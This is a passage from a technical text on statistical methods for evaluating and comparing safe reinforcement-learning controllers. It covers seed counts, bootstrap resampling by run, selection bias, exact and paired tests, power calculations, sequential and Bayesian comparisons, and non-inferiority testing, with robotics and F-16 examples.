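PS2-RL was safe in all 10,000 episodes on each task, but ten perfect training runs alone give a Wilson lower limit of only 72 per cent for the share of training runs that would do as well. A simpler method, which subtracted a large penalty for each violation, also had ten perfect runs on the unicycle. The stronger evidence for PS2-RL is a proof that the safety layer keeps the system safe whatever the network outputs, provided the model of the dynamics is exact and the system starts in a state from which the backup controller can recover.

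Another way to assess a method is to count the training runs whose controllers meet a fixed standard. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Ant with a recovery controller, which takes over whenever the body leaves a chosen safe region. All ten of their training runs reached a fixed success threshold (Wilson interval 72 to 100 per cent), compared with 2 of 10 for a variant that left out part of the method (6 to 51 per cent) and none for any of five competing methods (0 to 28 per cent for each).

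For a temporal-logic task, the standard could be that a trained controller satisfies the specification in at least 95 of 100 episodes. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of training runs meet this standard, a tester would need 29 runs, all of which meet it.

### How many runs are enough

*CRAX* is a set of simulated robot tasks that run on graphics processors, which makes repeated training practical. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) estimate that its full evaluation takes two weeks on one processor, compared with almost a year for the older Safety-Gymnasium software. They trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, for a total of 1,280 training runs, and calculated how quickly the 95 per cent interval around the mean final score narrows. The scores are reward and violation cost, so the percentages below are not errors in a satisfaction rate.

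With two seeds, the interval extended an average of about 90 per cent of the mean to either side, compared with 40 per cent with three seeds and 22 per cent with five. On Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk with some of its feet off the ground, the two-seed interval extended 382 per cent to either side.

Some of this early narrowing may come from how researchers calculate intervals. If s is the standard deviation across runs, Student's t distribution gives an interval of ±9.0s for two runs, ±2.5s for three and ±1.2s for five. The interval changes this much because two or three runs give a very poor estimate of the spread.

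Tomilin and colleagues conclude that using more than five seeds brings little improvement on most tasks, and they use ten for their main results. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5 per cent on the two easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the three hardest. Whether five is enough depends on the size of the difference to be detected. If observed satisfaction rates have a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, five runs give an interval of about ±10 percentage points and 20 runs give ±3.7. Five runs would therefore be too few to distinguish a method with 90 per cent satisfaction from one with 95 per cent.

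A narrow interval from three runs can also be due to luck. On Reacher Reach, where a two-part arm must reach a target while avoiding hazards, and Point Push, where a small robot pushes a block to a goal, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the other 17 did not. Even with 20 seeds, the intervals on the hardest tasks remained at about 30 per cent because training occasionally failed to produce a useful controller. If one run in five fails like this, three runs will all succeed 51 per cent of the time, and the interval calculated from them will not reflect the risk of failure.

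### Resampling by training run

The bootstrap is a way to calculate an interval by resampling the observed data. For a claim about a method, the tester has to resample whole training runs:

1. From the m runs, draw m at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the episodes of each run together.
2. Calculate the mean satisfaction rate of the drawn runs.
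3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the means.

Suppose five controllers satisfy the formula in 99, 97, 95, 93 and 70 of 100 episodes, a mean of 90.8 per cent. Pooling the 500 episodes gives an interval of about 88 to 93 per cent, while resampling by run gives 80 to 97 per cent. The wider interval reflects the possibility that poor runs like the last one are more common, or rarer, than one in five. Resampling the episodes as well is unnecessary because each run's rate already includes the chance variation between its episodes.

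Resampling cannot make up for too few runs. With three runs, about 1 in 27 resamples (3.7 per cent) consists of the lowest run drawn three times, and the same share consists of the highest. Each share exceeds the 2.5 per cent that a 95 per cent interval leaves out at each end, so the interval extends from the lowest run to the highest. That range contains the method's true median only 75 per cent of the time.

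In *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used resampling by run to assess a new training signal for simulated driving. During training, CLIP, an existing model, rated how well images of the scene matched written descriptions of good and bad driving, and the ratings added a bonus to the reward. They compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian, which penalises violation cost with a weight that adjusts during training. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its violation cost was more than four times the permitted average.

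On the hardest setting, each method had ten training runs with different seeds, and each resulting controller ran for 50 test episodes. The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent with the new signal, a reduction of 12.2 points. If the episodes were independent, the interval for this reduction would be about 7 to 18 points. Resampling by run widens it to 3 to 22 points, which still excludes zero. The new signal also had the lower catastrophe rate in nine of the ten pairs of runs with matching seeds, so the pooled result did not come from one or two unusual controllers.

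Tetteh and Fleming also trained another set of controllers with the same effective configuration as the new method. On the hardest setting, the pooled catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 8.2 points, two thirds of the measured improvement. This difference is not surprising, because the resampling interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs, so the means of ten runs and five runs would typically differ by about 6 points. On the four seeds that both sets shared, the difference was 11.5 points, so reusing a seed number evidently did not reproduce the same controller. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but have only an imprecise estimate of its size.

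The improvement did not extend to the other driving settings. On the medium setting, with five seeds, the rates were 26.0 and 28.0 per cent, and the interval for the difference included zero. On the easiest setting, the new signal raised the catastrophe rate from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent. The interval for that increase was 5 to 35 points, which is probably too narrow because it is based on only three seeds per method. Even on the hardest setting, some of the improvement may have come from inactivity, since 28.6 per cent of the new method's episodes had no violation cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian.

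### Choosing a checkpoint, a run or a setting

A controller's satisfaction probability can rise and fall during training, so researchers often save several checkpoints and keep the one that scores best. On average, the best score overestimates that checkpoint's satisfaction probability, as it does when a tester picks the best of several controllers. The overestimate is large when the tester runs few episodes per checkpoint. If ten checkpoints all have a satisfaction probability of 90 per cent and the tester runs ten episodes with each, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 98.6 per cent.

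Yun and colleagues largely avoid this bias because they use the ten-episode scores only to choose the checkpoint for the 1,000-episode test. The resulting rates describe the whole procedure of training, periodic testing and selection. An engineer who keeps the final network instead may get a worse controller, so a comparison is fair only if every method follows the same selection rule.

Choosing the best training run is a sensible way to pick a controller to use, but its result does not describe a typical run. The difference is larger when runs vary widely. To measure the value of training with the safety layer, Yun and colleagues compared the best-tracking of ten PS2-RL quadrotor controllers with a controller that had trained without the layer and used it only during testing. The selected controller's errors in position, velocity and orientation were 45, 44 and 41 per cent lower.

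Averaging all ten PS2-RL runs instead would give reductions of about 33, 22 and 6 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the controller without safety training was the starting point for the selected run, and the other nine runs may have started from different controllers. It still suggests that much of the advantage in orientation came from selecting the best run.

Tuning biases comparisons between methods in the same way. In Tomilin and colleagues' main results for Point Push, FOCOPS had the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limit on violation cost. Three of its competitors build on PPO, a training algorithm with a "clip" setting that limits how far each update can change the policy. In a separate tuning study with three seeds and shorter training, lowering this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 reversed the ranking.

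| Method | Main results, 10 seeds | Tuning study, clip 0.3 | Tuning study, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 26.6 | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO-PID | 17.2 | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 47.7 | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS | 64.3 | 50.3 | does not use the setting |

The violation costs stayed close to the limit of 25 per episode, with P3O slightly above it at 25.9. FOCOPS's best reward in any tuning experiment on this task was 71.2, reached with longer training. Based on only three seeds per setting, FOCOPS was therefore ahead at the default settings but behind after tuning.

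The tuning experiments also show why a researcher should not compare a tuned result with a figure from another table. On Reacher Reach, P3O earned an average of 31.4 over three seeds in one tuning experiment and 98.6 over ten seeds in the main results, with the same reported settings and training length. All five methods that appear in both tables scored lower in the tuning experiment, so the cause was probably some other difference in the set-up, not just unlucky seeds.

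Even if tuning has no real effect, a researcher who tries more settings will report a better result. Suppose ten settings all produce a mean satisfaction probability of 90 per cent, and the researcher tests each with five training runs and 100 episodes per run. With a standard error of 0.038, the best of the ten will average about 96 per cent. A competing method with the same mean, run only at its default setting, would average 90, so the tuned method would appear 6 points better.

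More test episodes with the same 50 controllers would hardly reduce this gap, because most of it comes from random variation between training runs. The researcher has to give each method a similar tuning budget, fix the chosen settings, and then train new controllers with seeds that were not used in tuning.

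## Comparing two controllers on few episodes

To compare two finished controllers, the tester needs only test episodes, since the networks no longer change. But both satisfaction rates are uncertain, so the difference between them is less certain than either rate. With 20 episodes per controller, a gap of 20 percentage points can easily arise by chance.

### One F-16 controller, run in three ways

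Beirami and Islam used PPO to train a single network that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft. Its task is to hold a commanded airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. Only the airspeed and engine power change, because the simulator keeps the rest of the aircraft in straight, level flight. An episode lasts 60 seconds, with a new throttle setting every 0.1 seconds. The specification covers only the last W seconds, up to the end of the episode at time T:

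□_[T−W, T] (|V − V*| / V* ≤ τ)

V is the airspeed and V* is the commanded airspeed. With τ = 0.05 and W = 10, an aircraft commanded to fly at 500 feet per second has to stay within 25 feet per second of that speed for the last 10 seconds.

The plain version sends the network's throttle setting straight to the engine. The second version adds a rule-based filter that limits how much the throttle can change in one step. Beirami and Islam call this an STL shield, although the rule they describe never evaluates the STL formula. The third version uses a conformal filter, which predicts the airspeed with a linear model and adds an error margin based on earlier episodes. The filter then searches for a throttle setting that keeps the robustness positive even in the worst case within that margin. If there is none, it picks the setting with the highest worst-case robustness.

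Each version ran for 20 episodes in each of four scenarios. The table shows how many episodes satisfied the specification, with the mean robustness in brackets.

| Scenario | Tolerance and window | Disturbances | Plain | Rule-based filter | Conformal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, 10 s | none | 20 (0.044) | 20 (0.044) | 20 (0.044) |
| Mild | 4%, 8 s | small limit on throttle changes, low noise | 20 (0.030) | 20 (0.032) | 20 (0.032) |
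| Moderate | 3%, 6 s | throttle cap, more delay or noise | 18 (0.016) | 19 (0.021) | 20 (0.020) |
| Strong | 2%, 5 s | different aerodynamic model, throttle cap, stronger noise and delay, jump in commanded speed | 12 (0.006) | 15 (0.017) | 19 (0.017) |

Beirami and Islam conclude that the conformal filter gives a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under changed conditions. But they calibrated its error margin in nominal flight, to cover only 70 per cent of the one-step prediction errors. That margin doesn't guarantee any particular share of satisfied episodes, especially not with a different aerodynamic model. The evidence for the 95 per cent satisfaction rate in the strong scenario is therefore the 20 episodes themselves.

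### Fisher's exact test

In the strong scenario, the plain controller and the conformal filter have these results:

| | Satisfied | Violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Conformal | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 31 | 9 | 40 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the nine violations this unevenly. Suppose both versions violate the formula with the same unknown probability q. The probability of x violations in the first n₁ episodes and v − x in the other n₂ is then

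C(n₁, x) C(n₂, v − x) qᵛ (1 − q)ⁿ¹⁺ⁿ²⁻ᵛ

The probability of v violations in all n₁ + n₂ episodes is C(n₁ + n₂, v) qᵛ (1 − q)ⁿ¹⁺ⁿ²⁻ᵛ. Dividing the first expression by the second removes q, so the tester doesn't need to know it:

P(x) = C(n₁, x) C(n₂, v − x) / C(n₁ + n₂, v)

The probability that the plain controller has 8 of the 9 violations is 125,970 × 20 / 273,438,880 = 0.0092. The probability that it has all 9 is 167,960 / 273,438,880 = 0.0006. These add up to 0.0098. The two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, which doubles the total to p = 0.020.

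If the two versions were equally good, about 2 per cent of such tests would produce a split at least this uneven. This figure is not the probability that they are equally good.

A p-value doesn't show the size of the difference, so the tester should also calculate an interval for it. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. If p̂₂ is the higher rate, d = p̂₂ − p̂₁, and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits, the interval runs from

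d − √((p̂₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − p̂₁)²) to d + √((u₂ − p̂₂)² + (p̂₁ − l₁)²)

| Comparison in the strong scenario | p | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 12/20, conformal 19/20 | 0.020 | 35 points | 9 to 57 |
| Rule-based 15/20, conformal 19/20 | 0.18 | 20 points | −3 to 42 |
| Plain 12/20, rule-based 15/20 | 0.50 | 15 points | −13 to 40 |

The conformal filter was probably better than no filter. It was the only filter that improved significantly on the plain controller, but this doesn't show that it is better than the rule-based filter. The direct comparison of the two filters gives p = 0.18, so 20 episodes each are too few to show that the more complicated conformal filter is worth using.

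Fisher's test is cautious with small samples. An alternative is Barnard's test, which considers every possible value of q and uses the one that gives the largest p-value. For the plain controller and the conformal filter, that p-value is about 0.01. Both tests are legitimate, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the results.

### Correcting for several comparisons

Three versions in four scenarios allow 12 pairwise comparisons. If a tester ran 12 independent comparisons between equally good controllers, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 12 comparisons, p has to be below 0.05/12 = 0.0042. The smallest p-value in the F-16 study is 0.020, so none of its comparisons meets the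 corrected threshold.

This limit is somewhat strict, because nine of the comparisons could not have been significant. No pair in the first three scenarios had more than three violations in total, and even if one version had all three, p would be 0.23. Counting only the three comparisons in the strong scenario raises the limit to 0.0167. Fisher's p-value of 0.020 is still slightly above that, whereas Barnard's would be below it.

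A tester who had planned only two comparisons, the conformal filter against each alternative, would have a significance threshold of 0.025 and could report a significant improvement over the plain controller. Because the number of planned comparisons can change the conclusion drawn from the same episodes, readers need to know which comparisons the tester planned in advance. For a paper that proposes a new filter, the most important comparison is usually with the best existing filter.

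### Mean robustness, settling time and missing costs

In the strong scenario, both filters have a mean robustness of 0.017, even though one satisfied the formula in 15 episodes and the other in 19. Beirami and Islam explain that two controllers can have the same mean but different numbers of negative values, which is true in general but can't account for these figures.

Robustness is the tolerance minus the largest relative error in the window, so it can't exceed 0.02. If 15 of the 20 episodes reached this maximum and the other five were just below zero, the mean would be at most 15 × 0.02/20 = 0.015. A mean that rounds to 0.017 requires at least 17 satisfied episodes. Either the reported count of 15 or the reported mean of 0.017 is wrong, or they come from different tolerances. If the rule-based filter satisfied the formula in 17 episodes, comparing that with the conformal filter's 19 gives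 p = 0.60 in Fisher's test, which is almost no evidence that the conformal filter is better.

The filters also slowed the aircraft's response. When the commanded speed fell from 500 to 450 feet per second under nominal conditions, the plain controller settled in about 2.3 seconds. The rule-based filter took 4.7 seconds and the conformal filter 6.3, and all three ended with the same error of about 1.45 feet per second. The specification doesn't penalise this delay because it covers only the end of a 60-second episode. A pilot who needs a quick change of speed might still prefer the plain controller.

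These settling times come from a nominal test, so they don't show how much each filter slowed the response in the strong scenario. The stress results don't include control cost either, so a reader can't tell whether the conformal filter achieved its higher satisfaction rate with less throttle movement or with more. A natural measure of control cost would be the sum of squared throttle changes, which the training reward already penalises, along with fuel use if the simulator can estimate it.

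### Is 100 out of 100 better than 99?

In Singh and Saha's comparison of training rewards, several controllers differ by a single safe episode. For example, the Hopper controller trained with the classical reward was safe in 99 of 100 episodes, and the one trained with SSS was safe in all 100. Fisher's test gives p = 1 for this comparison, because the only violation in the 200 episodes had to occur under one controller or the other. The interval for the difference runs from −3 to 5 percentage points, so the controller with 99 safe episodes could well be the safer one.

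If one controller has no violations in 100 episodes, another needs at least six in 100 for the difference to reach p < 0.05. Five violations give p = 0.059 and six give p = 0.029. The softmax walker, with 94 safe episodes, therefore differs significantly from the SSS walker, with 100, if this is the only comparison. But SSS has four rivals on each of five bodies with a safety part, which makes 20 comparisons and lowers the threshold to 0.0025 under a Bonferroni correction. Only extreme differences, such as 0/100 against 100/100, survive this correction. With 20 episodes per controller, the minimum at the 0.05 level is five violations, so 16/20 is not significantly worse than 20/20.

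### Running both controllers on the same seeds

If both controllers run on the same evaluation seeds, the tester can compare them seed by seed. McNemar's test uses only the seeds on which one controller succeeds and the other fails, because the remaining seeds show no difference between the two.

Suppose controllers A and B each run on the same 100 seeds:

| | B satisfies | B violates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
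| A satisfies | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| A violates | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They disagree on 12 seeds, and B wins 10 of them. If the controllers were equally good, each of the 12 would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × (C(12, 0) + C(12, 1) + C(12, 2)) / 2¹² = 2 × 79/4,096 = 0.039

Fisher's test on the same totals, 80/100 and 88/100, gives a p-value of 0.18. Pairing helps here because the controllers fail on many of the same seeds. If their failures were unrelated, only B would succeed on about 18 seeds and only A on about 10, and McNemar's test would also give 0.18.

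Beirami and Islam describe their episodes as independent and don't mention shared seeds. With shared seeds, a paired test of the plain controller against the conformal filter would give a split of 7 to 0 (p = 0.016) if the filter's single violation fell on a seed where the plain controller also failed, and 8 to 1 (p = 0.039) otherwise. For the two filters, the possible p-values are 0.125 and 0.22, so a paired test would not have shown a significant difference between them.

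When one controller has a perfect score, the totals are enough to fill in the paired table, because every violation by the other controller is a disagreement. If Singh and Saha used the same 100 seeds for the softmax and SSS walkers, the disagreements split 6 to 0 and p is 2/2⁶ = 0.031. This is close to the 0.029 from Fisher's test because there are no shared failures for pairing to remove.

Pairing works well only if a seed fixes the same conditions whatever the controller does. If a program draws random numbers in sequence and one controller falls early, later draws may no longer match. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), a study of simulated robots that share out tasks, avoids this problem when randomly choosing which messages to send. Each choice depends on the scenario's seed and the message's details, so the same message gets the same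 draw under every policy with the same communication setting.

On a real robot, the tester can only match conditions approximately. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend overlaying a reference image on the camera view to put objects back in the same place. They tested two policies for folding a T-shirt from five starting arrangements, five times each. Both policies always succeeded from three arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who gave one policy more easy arrangements could have measured a large difference between two similar policies.

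Conditions can also drift. One of the shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four of these arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, it succeeded in 0 of 8 from the same four (Fisher's test, p = 0.002). If the tester had run one policy before the move and its rival afterwards, they would have wrongly blamed the rival for the drop. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore recommend alternating the policies within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.

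### How many episodes a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. For two unpaired rates p₁ and p₂ with mean p̄, a two-sided test with a 5 per cent error and 80 per cent power needs about

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes per controller. For rates of 0.6 and 0.7, this is (1.96 × 0.675 + 0.84 × 0.671)²/0.01, or about 356.

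| True satisfaction probabilities | Episodes per controller |
|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.95 | 22 |
| 0.75 and 0.95 | 49 |
| 0.60 and 0.75 | 152 |
| 0.60 and 0.70 | 356 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 435 |

Fisher's test needs somewhat more episodes because it is conservative. For satisfaction rates of 0.99 and 1.00, the formula's approximation is poor, but an exact calculation is simple. The weaker controller must produce at least six violations for the difference to be significant, and the chance of that reaches 80 per cent at about 790 episodes per controller.

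Halving the difference between two controllers roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed to detect it, so researchers who improve a controller in small steps need ever larger tests. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) compared two general-purpose policies on a real robot arm that had to put a carrot on a plate. The policies succeeded in 68 and 76 per cent of 100 trials each, which was not a significant difference. They estimate that confirming a difference of that size would take about 500 trials per policy (the formula gives 494), an order of magnitude more than is usual in the field.

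### Why "not significant" does not mean equal

If the two F-16 filters had true satisfaction probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95, Fisher's test with 20 episodes each would detect the difference only 30 per cent of the time. A p-value of 0.18 is therefore roughly what a tester should expect even if the conformal filter prevents four fifths of the violations. The interval is also inconclusive, since it includes both a slight disadvantage and an advantage of 42 percentage points.

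Even controllers with perfect scores may differ in their true satisfaction rates. All three F-16 versions satisfied the formula in 20 of 20 nominal episodes, but the interval for the difference between any two of them extends 16 percentage points in each direction.

Two controllers can also have similar success rates but fail in different ways. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that had to pick up an energy bar and place it on a tray. One succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the other in 14. The first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early in six attempts, while the second picked it up every time but failed to place it on the tray in six. For grasping alone, the results are 14/20 and 20/20, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.020. This comparison was chosen after seeing the failures, so the result needs confirmation on new episodes, but it is useful to an engineer who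 wants to repair either policy.

### Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian comparison gives the probability that one controller is better than the other. Many readers mistake a p-value for this probability. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs about each controller's satisfaction probability before the test. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With that prior, the updated distribution after k satisfied episodes out of n is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), which narrows as n grows.

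Kress-Gazit and colleagues used this method to compare two policies that flip a pancake with a spatula and serve it. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and policy B in 11 of 17. The updated distributions are Beta(16, 4) and Beta(12, 7), and the probability that B is better is 0.11. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.26 for the same counts.

They also varied the number of attempts while keeping the success rates about the same, to show why papers should report counts as well as percentages. With 5/6 and 6/9, the probability that B is better rises to 0.28. With 150/180 and 110/170, it falls below 1 in 10,000.

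For the two F-16 filters, the same method gives a 95 per cent probability that the conformal filter is better, although Fisher's test finds no significant difference. One reason is that the Bayesian probability is one-sided, while Fisher's test is two-sided and conservative. The prior also matters, because two independent uniform priors treat the filters as unrelated and so make a 20-point gap plausible before the test. Since both filters adjust the same network, a tester might reasonably expect similar results, and a prior that reflected this would pull the probability towards 50 per cent. With only 20 episodes each, the choice of prior can affect the conclusion, so the tester should state it and try at least one alternative.

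### Stopping when the answer is clear

If a tester gets p = 0.18, runs 20 more episodes and tests again, the chance of a false positive rises, as it does with each extra test of a single controller. With five equally spaced tests, each at the 5 per cent level, that chance is about 14 per cent.

Sequential tests allow the tester to check the results repeatedly as episodes accumulate. Wald's test, in its basic form, compares one unknown rate with fixed values, but here both rates are unknown. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed a test called STEP for this case. The tester chooses the permitted chance of a false claim and the maximum number of episodes per policy. Before any episode runs, a program works out which pairs of success counts justify a decision after each round. It assumes that the policies are equally good, which is the hardest case, and lets the chance of a false claim build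 up evenly until it reaches the permitted level at the maximum number of episodes.

In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel using two versions of the same policy. The early version succeeded in 56 per cent of 50 trials and the later one in 92 per cent. STEP could have stopped after 19 trials of each. With the maximum set to 500 trials instead of 50, it would have needed 23, only four more. In a simulated task where the success rates were closer, at 40 and 56 per cent, it needed 131 trials.

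Snyder and colleagues also tested whether one policy was better than another on all three of their simulated tasks. They ran each test at the 1 per cent level and added the error rates to get a 3 per cent limit for the combined claim. This correction was unnecessary because the claim required every test to succeed. If the policy is not better on some task, the combined claim can be wrong only if that task's test gives a false positive, which has at most a 1 per cent chance of happening. A correction is needed when any one success would count as a discovery.

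Sequential tests can also use scores more detailed than success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, which works for any score between 0 and 1. The tester runs the two policies in pairs of episodes and keeps a running value X, which starts at 1:

Xₙ₊₁ = (1 + ξ (r₁ − r₀)) Xₙ

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy in the next pair. The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one pair affects X. The program may adjust ξ after every pair but must fix it before reading the next one. If X reaches 1/α, the tester stops and concludes that the new policy has the higher mean score. If the new policy is not better, X does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

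With α = 0.05, X has to reach 20. Suppose the score is 1 for a satisfied episode and 0 for a violation, and ξ stays at 0.5. Each pair that only the new policy satisfies then multiplies X by 1.5, each pair that only the old policy satisfies halves it, and the rest leave it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss give X = 25.6, which is enough. Seven give 17.1, which is too low, although McNemar's test gives p = 0.016 for the same 7 to 0 split. When the number of episodes is fixed anyway, being able to stop at any time therefore makes the test less sensitive.

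*Beyond Binary Success* states this guarantee as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test has declared it better. The proof instead supports a limit on the probability that the test declares the new policy better when it is not.

Giving partial credit for completed subtasks reduced the number of episodes the most. Comparing two policies on five simulated tasks would have taken 2,000 episodes with fixed samples of 200 per policy and task. STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure, while N-SCORE needed 598 using partial credit. On real robots, with 500 planned episodes, STEP needed 376 and N-SCORE needed 286. N-SCORE loses its advantage when it uses only success-or-failure data, averaging about 120 episodes per policy in simulated comparisons, compared with 95 for STEP.

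N-SCORE requires independent pairs of episodes and a score with known limits, so it can test control cost if the control inputs have known limits. Snyder and colleagues also applied it to the rewards earned by policies controlling simulated bodies in MuJoCo. To distinguish policies trained with PPO from those trained with another algorithm, DDPG, N-SCORE needed 12 episodes of each on Hopper but 267 on an inverted pendulum, where their performance was similar but highly variable.

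A more detailed score also changes what the comparison establishes. N-SCORE could use robustness if the tester clipped it to a fixed range and rescaled it, but the test would then compare mean clipped robustness rather than the probability of satisfaction. On a real apple-cutting task, partial-credit scores separated the two policies after 29 episodes each, while success-or-failure scores left the comparison undecided after 50. The partial-credit result shows that the better policy completed more of the task on average, but not that it finished the task more often.

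### Testing "cheaper and no less compliant"

Engineers often want a controller that uses less effort without violating its specification more often. A significant reduction in effort together with a non-significant difference in satisfaction doesn't establish this, because a test on few episodes may fail to detect even a serious loss of safety. Establishing it takes a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the new controller's satisfaction rate is not lower than the old one's by more than a chosen margin.

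The tester first chooses a margin δ, the largest loss of satisfaction they would accept. The new controller passes the satisfaction test if the lower limit of the interval for p_new − p_old is above −δ. It passes the control cost test if the upper limit of the interval for c_new − c_old is below zero. Because the controller must pass both tests, the tester does not need to correct for running two.

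In Singh and Saha's Hopper results, for example, the controllers trained with SSS and softmax were both safe in 100 of 100 episodes, and both ran for almost the full 1,000 steps. Their reported control costs are 1,231 and 1,572, with standard deviations of 19 and 47 across episodes. The standard error of the difference is √((19² + 47²)/100) = 5.1, so the 95 per cent interval for the reduction with SSS is 331 to 351, or about 21 to 22 per cent. The interval for the difference in safety is −3.7 to 3.7 percentage points. The SSS controller therefore has a lower control cost, and it counts as no less safe if the margin is 5 points, but not if it is 2.

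Even if both controllers satisfy the specification in every episode, passing the test takes at least 73 episodes per controller with a 5-point margin, 189 with a 2-point margin and 381 with a 1-point margin. With 20 episodes each, as in the F-16 study, the lower limit on the difference is −16 points at best. If both controllers have a true satisfaction probability of 95 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of passing with a 5-point margin takes about 300 episodes each.

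Running both controllers on the same seeds can make the interval for the cost difference much narrower. If costs have the same standard deviation s under both controllers and a correlation of r across seeds, the variance of the difference per seed is 2s²(1 − r). With r = 0.9, this is a tenth of the unpaired value, so 20 shared seeds give about the same precision as 200 separate seeds per controller. If failures can end episodes early, the tester should also compare costs on the seeds where both controllers satisfied the specification.

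The robot-team study includes a complete test of this kind, with communication as the cost. The robots had to complete all their tasks, and the reference policy broadcast everything it knew at every step. The researchers set a margin of 5 points in advance, searched for policies that sent less, and then tested the selected policies and the reference on the same 3,000 new scenarios. For each selected policy, they calculated a lower limit for the share of scenarios that only the new policy completed and subtracted from it an upper limit for the share that only the reference completed. They also corrected for the 25 policies in the final test.

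With eight robots, one policy completed 96.3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 99.1 per cent for the reference. The lower limit on the difference was −4.4 points, which is within the margin, so the policy passed, with only 0.5 per cent of the reference's traffic. Another policy used slightly less traffic and had looked promising in the search, but it failed on the new scenarios. It completed 94.7 per cent of them. That loss of 4.4 points is within the margin, but the lower limit was −6.2. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* points out that failing such a test doesn't prove that a policy is insufficient. The test may only need more scenarios.

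The tester should choose the margin as carefully as the test. The policy that passed the test still failed in 3.7 per cent of scenarios, about four times the reference's 0.9 per cent. That increase may be acceptable if the failures are unfinished warehouse tasks, but few people would accept it if they were collisions. When the old controller is very safe, the tester should consider how many extra violations the margin would allow. If the old controller violates its specification in 1 per cent of episodes, a 5-percentage-point margin allows the new one to do so in almost 6 per cent.

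An idle controller would pass a test of satisfaction and control cost alone. With a 5-point margin, for example, the LSE swimmer, which hardly moved, would pass against the SSS swimmer. The tester therefore has to add a non-inferiority test for performance, for example one that sets a maximum acceptable loss of distance. Requiring a third test to pass doesn't increase the risk of a false claim, but it makes a true one harder to confirm. If each test has a 90 per cent chance of passing and the results are independent, all three pass 73 per cent of the time.
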